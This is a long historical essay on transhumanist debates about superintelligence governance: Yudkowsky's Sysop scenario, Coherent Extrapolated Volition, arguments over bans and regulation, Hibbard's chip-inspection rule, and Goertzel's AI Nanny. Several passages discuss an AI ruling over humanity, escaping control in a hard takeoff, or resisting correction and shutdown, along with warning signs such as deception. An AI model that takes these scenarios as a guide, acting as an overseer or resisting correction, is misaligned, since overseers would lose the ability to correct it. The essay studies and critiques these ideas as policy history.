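Eugene Leitl had already asked how one system could keep order across great distances. Light takes about four hours to travel from the Sun to Neptune, so a Sysop covering the Solar System would need parts that could act on their own. Leitl asked what the other parts would do if they rejected one part's decision. Yudkowsky replied on 18 September 2000 that he did not expect the parts to have conflicting motives, any more than he expected them to discover different laws of arithmetic.

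Parts of a Sysop with the same goals could still disagree about facts. Suppose the part near Neptune sees a resident build what looks like a weapon, and the part near the Sun has evidence that it is a telescope. The first part must either wait for the evidence and risk being too late to stop an attack, or act immediately and risk destroying a telescope. The parts would need a rule for such cases, though they should agree on one more easily than rival protection agencies would, since none of them gains from cheating.

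Fehlinger was more worried about how the Sysop might change over time. It would have to remain more intelligent than any group of its clients, or they might conspire against it. Its clients would want to become more intelligent, so it would have to keep improving itself, perhaps forever, and it might change in some way nobody had foreseen.

Yudkowsky's assurance that the AI would then give up the role covers only failures the AI can recognise. If its goals have changed, it may see nothing wrong. If the chance of such a change were one in a million each year, its goals would have only about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. To do much better, the AI would have to keep reducing the annual risk as it became more intelligent. Yudkowsky could reasonably expect it to try, but he could not show that it would succeed.

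On 7 December 2001, Jeff Bone and Brian Atkins argued on SL4 about dangers other than the residents and the Sysop. Bone recalled an actuary's estimate that people safe from disease, old age and violence would live only about 600 years on average before a fatal accident. He thought almost everyone would be dead by age 1,200, but at a constant risk about 14% would still be alive.

Bone's general point still holds after this correction. Over unlimited time, some accident becomes almost certain, and he listed possibilities such as a nearby supernova and a physics experiment that makes empty space collapse. He concluded that an AI that aimed to eliminate all involuntary risk would be attempting the impossible, but that a limited effort to reduce risk might be sensible. Brian Atkins answered that a Sysop could tell people when it could not protect them and let them decide what to do. He thought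 a Sysop would be worth having even if it prevented only 10% of bad things.

That is a good answer to someone who rejects the Sysop for being imperfect, but Bone also worried about what people would give up for safety. He mentioned how the attacks of 11 September, less than three months earlier, had affected civil liberties. When Atkins said that a Sysop was about creating "the most perfect universe possible", Bone objected that people might never agree on what this meant. He also found it tautological to claim that a Friendly AI would never become something not worth the risk. Even so, he called the institute's work the best attempt so far and wanted superintelligence as soon as possible.

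### "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked"

By then Yudkowsky had told the Extropians list that he was giving up on the Sysop Scenario. On 5 December Bradbury had written that he disliked "court politics", in which people could develop only as fast as an overlord allowed. Yudkowsky replied the next morning with four lines in capital letters, saying that the scenario had nothing to do with the Singularity, Singularitarianism, the Singularity Institute or Friendly AI. He ended, "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked. Leave the Singularity blank."

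His reason was that a substantial minority of people, including "Extropian Elders", still pictured a tribal chief no matter how often he explained the scenario. He did not say they had found a mistake, and in the same message he continued to defend the Sysop, writing that people could develop without its help if they wanted but would have fewer routes to choose from.

Six minutes later, Yudkowsky forwarded his older SL4 post at the suggestion of the novelist Damien Broderick. In it, he defended the scenario as a prediction and rejected Broderick's alternative names for the Sysop, such as Custodian and Steward, because they implied human political authority. He also mentioned Michael Anissimov's idea that the first Friendly superintelligence might quietly change the laws of physics so that nobody could hurt anyone without consent. Yudkowsky asked what difference this would make, except to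 human psychology.

The two messages suggest that he stopped using the Sysop to describe the future but still believed in it as a forecast. Brian Atkins was still defending it on SL4 the following day. But without the scenario, the institute had no public account of what its AI would do once it became powerful, and critics could hardly be expected to trust a plan that left this out.

### Teaching machines right and wrong

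J. Storrs Hall, the nanotechnologist who devised utility fog, argued in *Ethics for Machines* (2000) that people should give intelligent machines a conscience before the machines surpassed them. He advised against instructions that singled out humans, because a machine more intelligent than people would find loopholes or reprogram itself. He preferred to teach machines a universal ethics that they would also find valuable when they built still more intelligent successors.

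If Hall's plan worked, many independent machines could behave well without a Sysop. A machine that expects to have more powerful successors has a reason to support a rule that protects the weak. But that reason disappears if the machine can become the most powerful mind and never build a rival. It would then have to care about Hall's universal ethics for their own sake, and Yudkowsky was trying to build an AI like that.

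The AI developer Peter Voss and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard published critiques of the Singularity Institute's guidelines for Friendly AI. Hibbard's first complaint was that the institute had made a "fundamental error" by overlooking the importance of politics. Yudkowsky answered this complaint in May 2003.

### What people would want if they knew more

In May 2004, Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that the first superintelligence should have a new goal, which was to work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on the wishes that people would then share (Yudkowsky 2004). He thought a harder part of the problem was designing an AI whose goals would stay what the programmers intended and would not lead it to wipe out humanity.

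He started with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. It is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision, but Yudkowsky used "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. To extrapolate Fred's volition, the AI predicts what he would choose if it changed certain things about him:

- If he knew more, he would ask for box B.
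- If he thought faster, he might find a simpler way to get something he wanted.
- If he were more the person he wished to be, he might give up a wish that he would be ashamed of. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill Steve and claims that it is to protect other people, but he really hates Steve and believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. Without the hatred, he would be horrified by the idea.
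- If he had "grown up farther together" with everyone else, his wishes would also reflect what people learn from one another.

Yudkowsky named three things that can make such a prediction less useful. "Spread" means it has several likely outcomes. "Muddle" means the wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. Fred would accept box B at once, but he might need years of education to understand some of his other extrapolated wishes.

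### Finding what people agree on

The AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes and look for agreement among them, which Yudkowsky called coherence. Coherence would depend on how strong and clear the wishes were, as well as how many people shared them. He suggested that a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%, but he gave no formula for weighing them.

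The AI would need more agreement to bring about a particular future than to prevent one. Yudkowsky's example was an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody alive can understand. This would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic, the AI would leave the problem unsolved and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. This precaution is useful only if the AI measures the chaos correctly, and its programmers would have to write the test for this before seeing anyone's extrapolated wishes.

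### A starting point that can replace itself

Yudkowsky called the programmers' procedure for extrapolating wishes the "initial dynamic". It did not have to be perfect, because its first task would be to find out what procedure people would prefer. He imagined the process roughly like this:

1. The programmers write a procedure that is good enough to answer complex questions about what people would want.
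2. The AI uses it to extrapolate people's wishes, perhaps from detailed models of their brains.
3. It asks what code humanity would want to run.
4. It improves the procedure or replaces it, possibly with a legislature or a constitution. If people would not want any such system, it shuts down.

In a June 2004 post to SL4 about coherent extrapolated volition, which he then called "collective volition", Yudkowsky gave his most direct answer to people who imagined the AI as a ruler. He argued that humanity's extrapolated wishes would decide what the AI's code should be, if it worked correctly, and that the AI would not be a separate agent trying to satisfy humanity.

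Yudkowsky revised his proposal for coherent extrapolated volition while he was still writing it. He had confused the initial dynamic, or starting procedure, with a description of a "Nice Place to Live", which might have a few background rules simple enough for everyone to learn. He realised that his rules about coherence belonged mainly in the Nice Place to Live, because they could make a bad starting procedure too hard to replace. If every rule change requires compromise, people will find it very hard to agree to drop that requirement. He therefore wanted a sufficiently strong agreement to be able to rewrite the procedure completely.

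LessWrong's old encyclopedia entry *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* claims that Yudkowsky considered the whole idea obsolete almost immediately after publishing it. Yudkowsky's paper does not support this. He did write that the essay was already obsolete, but he was referring to his confusion of two purposes, and he went on to defend the initial dynamic. He also said that he might abandon the idea in 2005.

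### What the new proposal answers

Coherent extrapolated volition improves on the Sysop mainly by leaving the form of government open. Humanity might choose a Sysop, many independent civilisations or something nobody has thought of. It answers the four kinds of objection to different degrees:

| Objection | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Programmers no longer choose humanity's future | They still write the first procedure and could get it wrong |
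| Single failure | The AI shuts down if it finds wishes too chaotic | An error it cannot detect still affects everyone |
| Exit | Shared wishes could abolish the system | One person may be unable to leave alone |
| Consent | The AI looks for wishes that people would have on reflection | Nobody actually agrees to anything before it starts |

The programmers could still have a large influence. Yudkowsky called them "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no more votes than anyone else, but he recognised that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each approved by the humanity it extrapolated. An AI that consulted only the humanity extrapolated by its own procedure could therefore reach the answer that its programmers' choices had favoured. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI might compare many starting procedures to see whether one stood out, but it would still need a standard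 for comparing them.

Consent is the most awkward problem. Yudkowsky thought that in ordinary life, if Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and he distrusted politicians who claimed to know better. He allowed an AI to go further because it could predict people more accurately and would lack the human tendency to meddle. But the AI might then bring about a future that Fred rejects but would choose if he were better informed. Samantha Atkins's question about decisions made for people's own good therefore applies to this proposal at least as much as to the Sysop.

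If a very detailed model of Fred is itself conscious, extrapolating billions of people could also create billions of new ones, whom the AI would delete when it finished. Yudkowsky had told Corwin not to run experiments on minds in that much detail. The AI would have to follow the same rule, which might limit how well it could predict people.

### Whose wishes count

The proposal takes into account the wishes of the billions of people now alive. Animals and future generations count only as far as those people would care about them. This might protect them quite well, since Yudkowsky suggested that people might one day regard caging chimpanzees as a crime. But chimpanzees and any conscious machines would depend entirely on human sympathy. In a society with uploads, someone who copied himself a million times before the AI started might also get a million times as much influence.

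Yudkowsky defended equal treatment of living humans by imagining a man called Dennis, who thinks it fair that he should own the world. He answered that even a selfish person who couldn't put his own name in Dennis's place should want the programmers to ignore such claims. This is a good argument against favouring one man, but a weaker one against including more beings, because a programmer who adds chimpanzees gains no power for himself.

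Extrapolated wishes may also fail to converge, because people with the same knowledge can still want different things. Yudkowsky expected some of this. In a remark quoted in LessWrong's *coherent extrapolated volition*, he says an AI should act only on the coherent parts of people's wishes and keep acceptable options open where those wishes could lead in several directions. For example, people might agree that nobody should turn the Earth into paperclips but disagree about how to divide the Solar System. The AI would then prevent the first and let people decide the second.

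A complete failure to converge would be more serious. The AI would shut itself down safely, but careless programmers might still build a destructive one. If they were a year behind, people would have only a year to think of something else.

Ben Goertzel, who had criticised the extropians' lack of compassion, suggested in 2010 that an AI should combine the values people already have, which he called "coherent aggregated volition". This avoids speculation about what people might become and would make the result easier for them to check, but it would also preserve their present moral mistakes. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to extrapolate from people's values partly because slavery had once seemed normal, and he suspected that some respectable modern practice would look just as bad later. The choice between the two proposals depends largely on whether an AI could tell moral progress from other changes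 of opinion.

### A goal for a later AI

Yudkowsky still treats coherent extrapolated volition as a serious goal, but not for the first superintelligence. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article he and other editors last updated in August 2023, proposes it for an extremely advanced AI whose makers are extremely confident that they can give it complicated goals. The article calls it "way too challenging" to be a good target for a first attempt.

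Yudkowsky was blunter in his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He wrote that human values were too complex for anyone to get such an AI right on the first try, and that its makers would get no second try if it was powerful enough to resist correction. He thought the alternative, an AI that would let people correct it or switch it off, was somewhat less hopeless, but he still did not expect it to work, because an AI pursuing almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from changing that goal.

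## Bans, regulation and democratic control since 2000

If nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that will accept correction, people could decide not to build one. Most extropians rejected this option when the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed it in 2000. Yudkowsky also rejected it, and he had just as little faith in government regulation. In 2023 he began asking governments for a worldwide ban on the technology, which he had once hoped to finish by 2010. Max More, who had answered Joy, was still arguing in January 2026 that people would die if a ban delayed the technology.

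### Joy's call for relinquishment

Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer company. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), he argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in two ways. A small group might need only knowledge to misuse these technologies, whereas a bomb requires rare materials and large facilities. Their products could also copy themselves. Joy called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

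Bill Joy did not think people could escape the danger by colonising space, since they would probably take it with them. He also rejected Drexler's active shields, because a shield strong enough to protect the biosphere might attack it, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He thought the only realistic choice was relinquishment, in which people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge.

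Joy admitted that this would be hard to verify. Inspectors would have to tell forbidden work from permitted work, which is harder than in nuclear physics because the commercial and military uses of these technologies overlap much more. He wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Scientists would take something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke the rules. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

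His best precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, which preceded the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. This shows that a powerful state will sometimes abandon a weapon it could build. It is poor evidence that a ban will hold, because the convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

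### More's reply

Max More replied on 7 May in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He called relinquishment unworkable because six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies that promised wealth, medicine and military power. Governments, he argued, had failed to stop the spread even of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. He thought a partial ban would be worse than none, since it would disarm responsible developers and leave the technology to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition".

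Max More supported voluntary precautions like those in the Foresight guidelines, but he expected reckless developers to ignore them. He therefore argued that open societies had to develop the technologies first and use them for defence. He also wanted people to merge with their machines gradually, so that there would be no separate race of robots to fear.

This argument is reasonable for nanotechnology, where a country with better machines may be able to stop an attack, but it is weaker for superintelligence. A country gains nothing by building a superintelligence first if it cannot control it, and More offered no method of control. He said only that people should think more about limiting runaway AI.

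More's ethical objection was that Joy had considered the harm new technology might do but ignored the harm of delaying it. Billions of people were ill or hungry, and everyone was ageing. More called ageing and death the "serial extinction" of humanity, which people overlook because it happens to one person at a time. He compared Joy to the philosopher Pascal, who argued that belief in God was a good bet because it required little sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward. Relinquishment would be a good bet only if it required little sacrifice and was likely to work, and More thought neither was true.

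He also wrote that relinquishment might be the wrong choice even if it did improve humanity's odds of survival, because mere survival was not enough. A person can reasonably risk his own life for knowledge and growth, but Joy worried that a few enthusiasts would make that choice for everyone else.

### Yudkowsky's case against regulation

The last chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* dealt with policy. Yudkowsky began by warning that people who find every risk of extinction equally unacceptable choose badly. They may prefer a plan with a 5% chance of avoiding all risk and a 95% chance of leading to a 90% risk over a plan with a certain 20% risk, even though the first plan's total risk is 85.5%.

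He had four main arguments against regulating AI:

- A committee would enforce whatever rules sounded most plausible. Every proposal he had heard was for some "unbreakable" restraint, like the laws that keep Isaac Asimov's fictional robots from harming people. He thought that an AI that had stopped wanting to be Friendly was already a lost cause, whatever restraints it had.
- A review board would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board. That benefit would have to outweigh the damage the board did by imposing its ideas on better projects.
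- Official approval would freeze one theory of Friendliness when researchers still needed to improve it. He applied this to his own theory too.
- No law could be both checkable in court and sufficient to produce a Friendly AI. An inspector can see whether a nanomachine's blueprint is encrypted, but not whether programmers have been honest with themselves about an AI's goals.

Yudkowsky illustrated the last argument with modular code, which programmers divide into self-contained parts. A law could force a bad programmer to write code that looked modular, but it could not make him understand how to write modular code. Yudkowsky preferred informal pressure from people who could judge a project as a whole.

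The last argument is the strongest, but it applies only to laws meant to make an AI benevolent. A law that forbids building a sufficiently large computer does not require a court to judge an AI's goals, so Yudkowsky needed a separate argument against bans.

### Why he thought a ban would fail

Yudkowsky began with Joy's use of "we". He wrote that a humanity united enough to give up AI could more easily end world hunger. As a test, he suggested that supporters of relinquishment first get every country to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

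He accepted that a ban might work against something like human cloning, where the aim is to keep it rare, but argued that a ban on AI fails if even one group succeeds. Even if the United States and most other countries outlawed AI, computing would keep getting cheaper, bringing it within reach of hostile states, then small factions and finally "a lone hacker in a basement".

Suppose an AI needs a computer that costs $1 billion when a ban begins, and the price of equal computing power halves every two years. An equally powerful computer would cost about $1 million after 20 years and about $1,000 after 40. A ban on AI that doesn't also restrict computers therefore eventually stops working, although 20 years would be valuable if people used the time well.

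Yudkowsky thought a ban would stop academics from spreading the theory of Friendly AI and leave development to people who cared less about safety. He also thought any delay made the problem harder, because faster computers would let programmers produce an AI by something like evolution, without having to understand it. Making such an AI Friendly would take so much extra work that a project that skipped that work would finish first. Under those conditions, he thought humanity might survive ten leading projects, "but not a hundred".

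His alternative was "selective support", meaning choosing the technology one wanted to arrive first and helping to develop it. A ban does nothing until its supporters have enough political power to pass it, whereas even one donor can help a project. He gave the Singularity Institute as an example. But supporters of a dangerous project can do the same, probably with more money. The strategy also assumes that people can speed up Friendly AI without speeding up other kinds of AI.

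### Hibbard's case for a regulator

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought Yudkowsky should worry about the corporations and governments that would own the most powerful AIs, rather than about researchers. *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard 2003; SIAI was the Singularity Institute) predicted that these AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. Hibbard expected the owners to build AIs that pursued profit or power, and he thought well-meaning researchers could not prevent this because their employers would own their discoveries. He wanted a public movement strong enough to make governments set up an agency that would monitor AI development and enforce rules.

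Yudkowsky replied the next day that there was "nothing to fight over". He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it fair ones and would understand morality too well to do something "small and mean", while anyone without this knowledge would lose control of the AI and die with everyone else. He was less afraid of villains than of people who used enormous computers to produce an AI they did not understand.

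The second half of this argument holds up better today than the first. Technical skill has never guaranteed good character, and Yudkowsky gave little reason to think it would here. But if nobody can yet control such an AI, its owner's ignorance is a bigger problem than his selfishness.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how fast AI would advance, which Ben Goertzel, who took part in the discussion, thought was their main disagreement. Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, which would give voters time to become alarmed and officials time to act. Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff, a very fast rise to superintelligence, in which the first AI might escape control before officials noticed it.

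### The rule Hibbard proposed

Yudkowsky then asked Hibbard for one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. He said no supporter of regulation had yet met this challenge. Hibbard answered on 29 May 2003, admitting that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement.

His rule would apply to any machine that could learn and carry out more than a set number of operations a second, perhaps 10¹⁵. Such a machine would have to start with human happiness as its only goal. It would recognise happiness with software that experts had trained on faces, voices and body language. Weather models and similar programs would be exempt.

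In the strict version of his plan, only a government project could build these machines. The looser version would allow licensed private projects, with inspectors working inside their design teams. Because few factories could make advanced chips, he suggested that each powerful chip include a control to switch it off if it ran in a large cluster without an inspection certificate. Police would recruit informers among AI designers. Treaties would create an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy.

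Yudkowsky objected to the goal, arguing that a machine rewarded for signs of happiness could satisfy the rule with drugs, or by replacing people with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Hibbard replied that any truly intelligent machine would learn what makes people happy over a lifetime, and would no more think of such a substitution than he would think of replacing his wife with a doll and a tape recording. This reply confuses a machine's knowledge with its goals, a distinction that Luke Muehlhauser later raised with him in *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*.

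The other half of Hibbard's proposal, on chips and inspections, does not depend on this mistake, but its threshold is out of date. Hibbard guessed that progress would stall at chips about a thousandth as powerful as the threshold. Since 2022 a single Nvidia H100, which companies buy by the tens of thousands to train AI, has been able to do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. Any law of this kind would need to give someone the power to revise the threshold.

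The argument ended in a quarrel about democracy. Yudkowsky wrote, "There is no divine right of democracy." He thought Congress was dangerous because it could not tell how little it knew. Samantha Atkins, who in 2000 had doubted that a small team could be trusted with an AI, did not trust the public either, complaining that most Americans believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map. Hibbard answered that people would have to choose between their elected representatives and the Singularity Institute.

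Three years later, Hibbard (2006) put the point more sharply in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He asked whether the institute meant to build the first AI and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked how anyone except a government would make other developers use its design. It was a good question, because coherent extrapolated volition could do nothing about an AI that somebody else built first.

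### Democratic transhumanism

James Hughes, the sociologist who had criticised the extropians' politics, made a broader case for public control. In 2004 he and Bostrom founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), and Hughes published the book *Citizen Cyborg*. The IEET's *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* sets out his view that people are generally happier when they take rational control of nature and society. He complained that transhumanists had neglected equality because most had been libertarians.

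Hughes agreed with the libertarians that people should control their own bodies, brains and reproduction, but he wanted a democratic state to test new technologies for safety and make them available to everyone. He also wanted international agencies to regulate technologies that could cause a catastrophe, instead of relinquishing them as Joy proposed.

According to an IEET report, Ronald Bailey, a libertarian science writer, objected that Hughes and his allies had "fetishized" democratic decisions at the expense of minority rights. His argument is reasonable for enhancement, since a majority that disliked longer lives or designer babies could forbid them to people who harmed nobody. It is much less persuasive for self-replicating weapons and superintelligence, where the minority's freedom puts the majority at risk.

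Hughes argued that citizenship should depend on being a person rather than being human, so an upload would presumably get a vote. His principles do not settle whether each copy of that upload should also get one. If each did, a single mind could win elections by copying itself.

Hughes knew that some transhumanists would prefer to leave politics to a superintelligence. His IEET essay *Problems of Transhumanism* contrasts this "technocratic absolutism" with liberal democracy. A critic in The New Atlantis pointed out that even Hughes said he would be tempted by the enlightened despotism of HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, if he could convince himself that it was the only way forward. Yudkowsky had convinced himself of roughly that in 2000, so the two men disagreed partly about whether such rule was necessary.

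### The proactionary principle

More turned his answer to Joy into a general rule for judging restrictions on technology. He opposed the precautionary principle. A common version, from 1998, says people should take precautions against a possible harm even before scientists have fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes the activity has the burden of proof. In *The Proactionary Principle (March 2008)* (2008), More complained that the precautionary principle strongly favours keeping things as they are.

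His alternative came out of the Vital Progress Summit, which the Extropy Institute held in February 2004. The institute's *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004) announced the summit as a challenge to President Bush's bioethics council, whose report *Beyond Therapy* had questioned the use of medicine to enhance healthy people. The speakers included Freitas, who in 2000 had asked for a moratorium on free-living artificial replicators.

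The early wording, reproduced in Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* (2004), starts from the value of the freedom to innovate. Under it, anyone considering a restriction should judge the risks by science rather than popular fear, account for the losses the restriction would cause, including missed opportunities, and choose measures in proportion to the danger. More (2005) circulated a longer version, also titled *The Proactionary Principle*, for comment. Later versions put the burden of proof on those who want the restriction and also rank threats. The Extropy Institute's *The Proactionary Principle* puts immediate threats before distant ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and irreversible effects before temporary ones. Decision makers should also set a date to review the restriction.

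More did not rule out regulation. He thought that regulatory agencies, if there had to be any, should use his principle.

### Applying it to a pause

Suppose governments are considering a five-year pause in building more powerful AI. Supporters say the pause would lower the chance that AI kills everyone. Opponents say the AI would cure diseases, so people would die waiting for it. If every death of someone now alive counts equally, the pause is worthwhile when:

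Reduction in the chance of extinction × people alive > deaths the AI would prevent each year × years of delay.

With 8 billion people alive, the pause has to reduce the risk by more than the amount in the right-hand column:

| Deaths the AI would prevent each year | Deaths from a five-year pause | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 million | 0.06 percentage points |
| 10 million | 50 million | 0.6 percentage points |
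| 40 million | 200 million | 2.5 percentage points |

The last row roughly describes an AI that ends deaths from ageing immediately. Even then, someone who expects the pause to lower the risk from 20% to 15% should support it. The proactionary principle can therefore justify a very restrictive measure. Max More deserves credit for a rule that makes people count both kinds of death.

The rest of the principle is less helpful. Illness is an immediate and certain threat, which counts against the pause, but extinction is irreversible, which counts in favour of it. More wants decisions to rest on available science, but no experiment measures the chance of extinction, so the outcome may depend on who has the burden of proof. Under the precautionary principle, developers have to show that the AI is safe, while under More's, supporters of a pause have to show that it is dangerous. Neither side can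 do this very well before somebody builds the AI.

### Yudkowsky's treaty

In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that governments should stop all large AI training runs worldwide and indefinitely. He wanted them to track every advanced AI chip, cap computing power and lower the cap as algorithms improved, and be prepared to use an airstrike to destroy a data centre that broke the rules. He and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), expanded the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They suggested that nobody should be allowed to own more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and they wanted to make it illegal to publish research on more powerful AI methods.

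Eight such chips can do about 10¹⁶ operations a second, roughly ten times Hibbard's limit. The chip monitoring, the threshold and the international inspectors resemble the plan Hibbard sent Yudkowsky in 2003. But Hibbard would have licensed machines above the limit if their goals met his standard, whereas Yudkowsky now thinks nobody knows how to write a standard that would work.

His premises have changed less than his conclusion:

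| Question | Yudkowsky in 2001 | Yudkowsky since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| How hard is it to make an AI Friendly? | It should take at most a tenth of the programmers' time | Nobody can do it with present methods |
| Who is likely to build the first superintelligence? | The researchers who understand AI best | Companies that do not understand their own systems |
| Could governments stop everyone? | No | Yes, if the major powers enforce a treaty |
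| Does cheaper computing make the danger worse? | Yes | Yes |
| Could officials check that an AI is safe? | No | No |

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky described realising that his original approach could have destroyed the world, because nothing guaranteed that the problem would be easy enough for him to solve. Modern AI made him more pessimistic. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), he now considers Friendly AI a failed project because companies build "black boxes" whose workings they cannot inspect.

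These black boxes also explain his second change. Companies automatically adjust billions of numbers in a large language model until it does well on its training data, rather than designing its abilities one by one. Yudkowsky warned of a similar situation in 2001, in which competition between projects became deadly.

Yudkowsky's view of bans changed last. As late as June 2022, in *AGI Ruin*, he wrote that people could not simply decide not to build AGI, because suitable chips were everywhere and algorithms kept improving. ChatGPT came out that November. In January 2024 his institute explained that it was moving from technical research to policy, because the research was unlikely to succeed in time and the public and governments had become more willing to listen. Hardware had also developed more as Hibbard had forecast than as Yudkowsky had. The most capable systems need huge data centres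 full of chips that only a few factories can make, so inspectors could find them. A hacker in a basement may still be able to build such a system later, which is why the treaty would also restrict research.

His old argument against regulation still holds, and it now supports a ban. If no rule can guarantee that an AI is safe, licensing does not work, but inspectors can still enforce a ban by counting chips.

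### The extropians meet again

On 9 January 2026, More, Yudkowsky, Anders Sandberg and the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More debated AI online. The writer of the Mindplex account describes himself as firmly pro-AI and does not always say who made which argument.

Max More repeated his argument against Bill Joy. Everyone is dying of old age, he said, and AI could help, so failing to use it is also a risk. His 2023 essay *Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress* had already opposed calls for a pause.

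Bostrom gave this position its most careful defence a few weeks later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Suppose people now have about 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if a superintelligence succeeded and removed ageing and disease. If *p* is the chance that it kills everyone instead, building it increases their expected years of life when:

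(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any *p* below about 97%. Even then, waiting may be better than accepting the risk today, because the risk may fall. If a ten-year delay cut *p* from 50% to 25%, the expected number of years would rise from 700 to about 1,050, minus a small amount for people who died during the delay. Bostrom favours moving quickly until superintelligence is within reach, then pausing briefly before using it fully.

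The calculation deliberately considers only people now alive, so it does not contradict Bostrom's earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003). That paper included people not yet born and concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point could be worth a delay of ten million years. More and Yudkowsky could agree on every probability and still disagree about a pause if only one of them counted future generations.

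### Layers of protection or one treaty

Others in the debate recommended the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each safeguard has holes but several together let little through. They also spoke of a "technological immune system", with vaccines against engineered diseases and "lawyer bots" against harmful AI. If four safeguards each independently miss one failure in ten, only one failure in 10,000 gets past all of them. But one in ten gets through if they all miss the same failures, and a superintelligence would look for failures that every safeguard misses.

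Layers are more promising against the weaker systems that come first, because people can learn from their failures and repair the holes. Robin Hanson's recent proposal relies on such early failures. In *Foom Liability* (2023), named after a slang word for a hard takeoff, he suggested that the owners of an AI that causes harm should pay:

Damages = (*M* + harm) × *F*ᴺ.

*M* and *F* are numbers that lawmakers would choose, with *F* greater than 1. *N* is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm, such as deceiving people, improving itself or resisting its owners. If an AI did $1 million of harm, *M* was $1 million, *F* was 3 and four signs contributed, the owners would pay ($1 million + $1 million) × 3⁴, or $162 million. Owners would need insurance, so insurers would have a reason to watch for the signs.

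This is an extropian solution in the tradition of Tom Bell's legal insurers, and it could work well if dangerous AIs usually cause small disasters before large ones. It has no effect on a developer whose first serious accident kills everyone, because no one would survive to sue. Yudkowsky expects that kind of accident, so he wants a treaty that stops the developer before it happens.

In the January debate, Yudkowsky said that the United States and China should be ready to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply. He would call the policy a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. In 1997, Mark Grant had asked Bostrom who had an army large enough to enforce a ban on Russia. That question is just as hard for Yudkowsky to answer, because a war that began with an airstrike on a nuclear-armed country might not stay conventional.

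Yudkowsky's best answer is that every government would have a selfish reason to comply with a treaty on superintelligence, so the treaty would not have to work mainly by force. If he is right about AI, a government that broke the treaty would be killed by its own machine, whereas breaking a nuclear treaty gives a government a weapon it can use. But governments have this reason to comply only if they believe him, and he did not persuade the three old friends he was debating.

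## What AI governance took from these debates

The four people who debated AI in January 2026 had known one another's arguments for many years, and some proposals now before governments closely resemble theirs. For example, policy researchers now study chips with a built-in off switch, much like the ones Hibbard proposed in 2003. They may have reached the idea independently, since people who face the same problem often find the same answer. The evidence of influence is stronger when a writer cites the earlier work, or when someone from the old debates later brings the same idea to a new institution.

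### A nanny for two hundred years

Ben Goertzel, who had criticised the extropians' lack of compassion, qualifies on both counts. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), Goertzel discussed Yudkowsky's Friendly AI and Joy's relinquishment by name and found neither practical. He suggested building a mildly superhuman AI to keep order while people worked out how to create a Friendly superintelligence. His "AI Nanny" would have these features:

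- It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with a strong inhibition against changing its intelligence quickly.
- It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots.
- It would help to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would stop any technology that threatened its work.
- It would resist changing its goals but listen to thoughtful people who believed it was misreading them.
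- It would avoid doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.
- It would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel thought nobody could halt technology, and that it would let ever smaller and less skilled groups do more damage while people became less able to keep watch. He also thought an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than a reliably Friendly superintelligence. He disliked the idea and compared it to government, which he also found odious but necessary.

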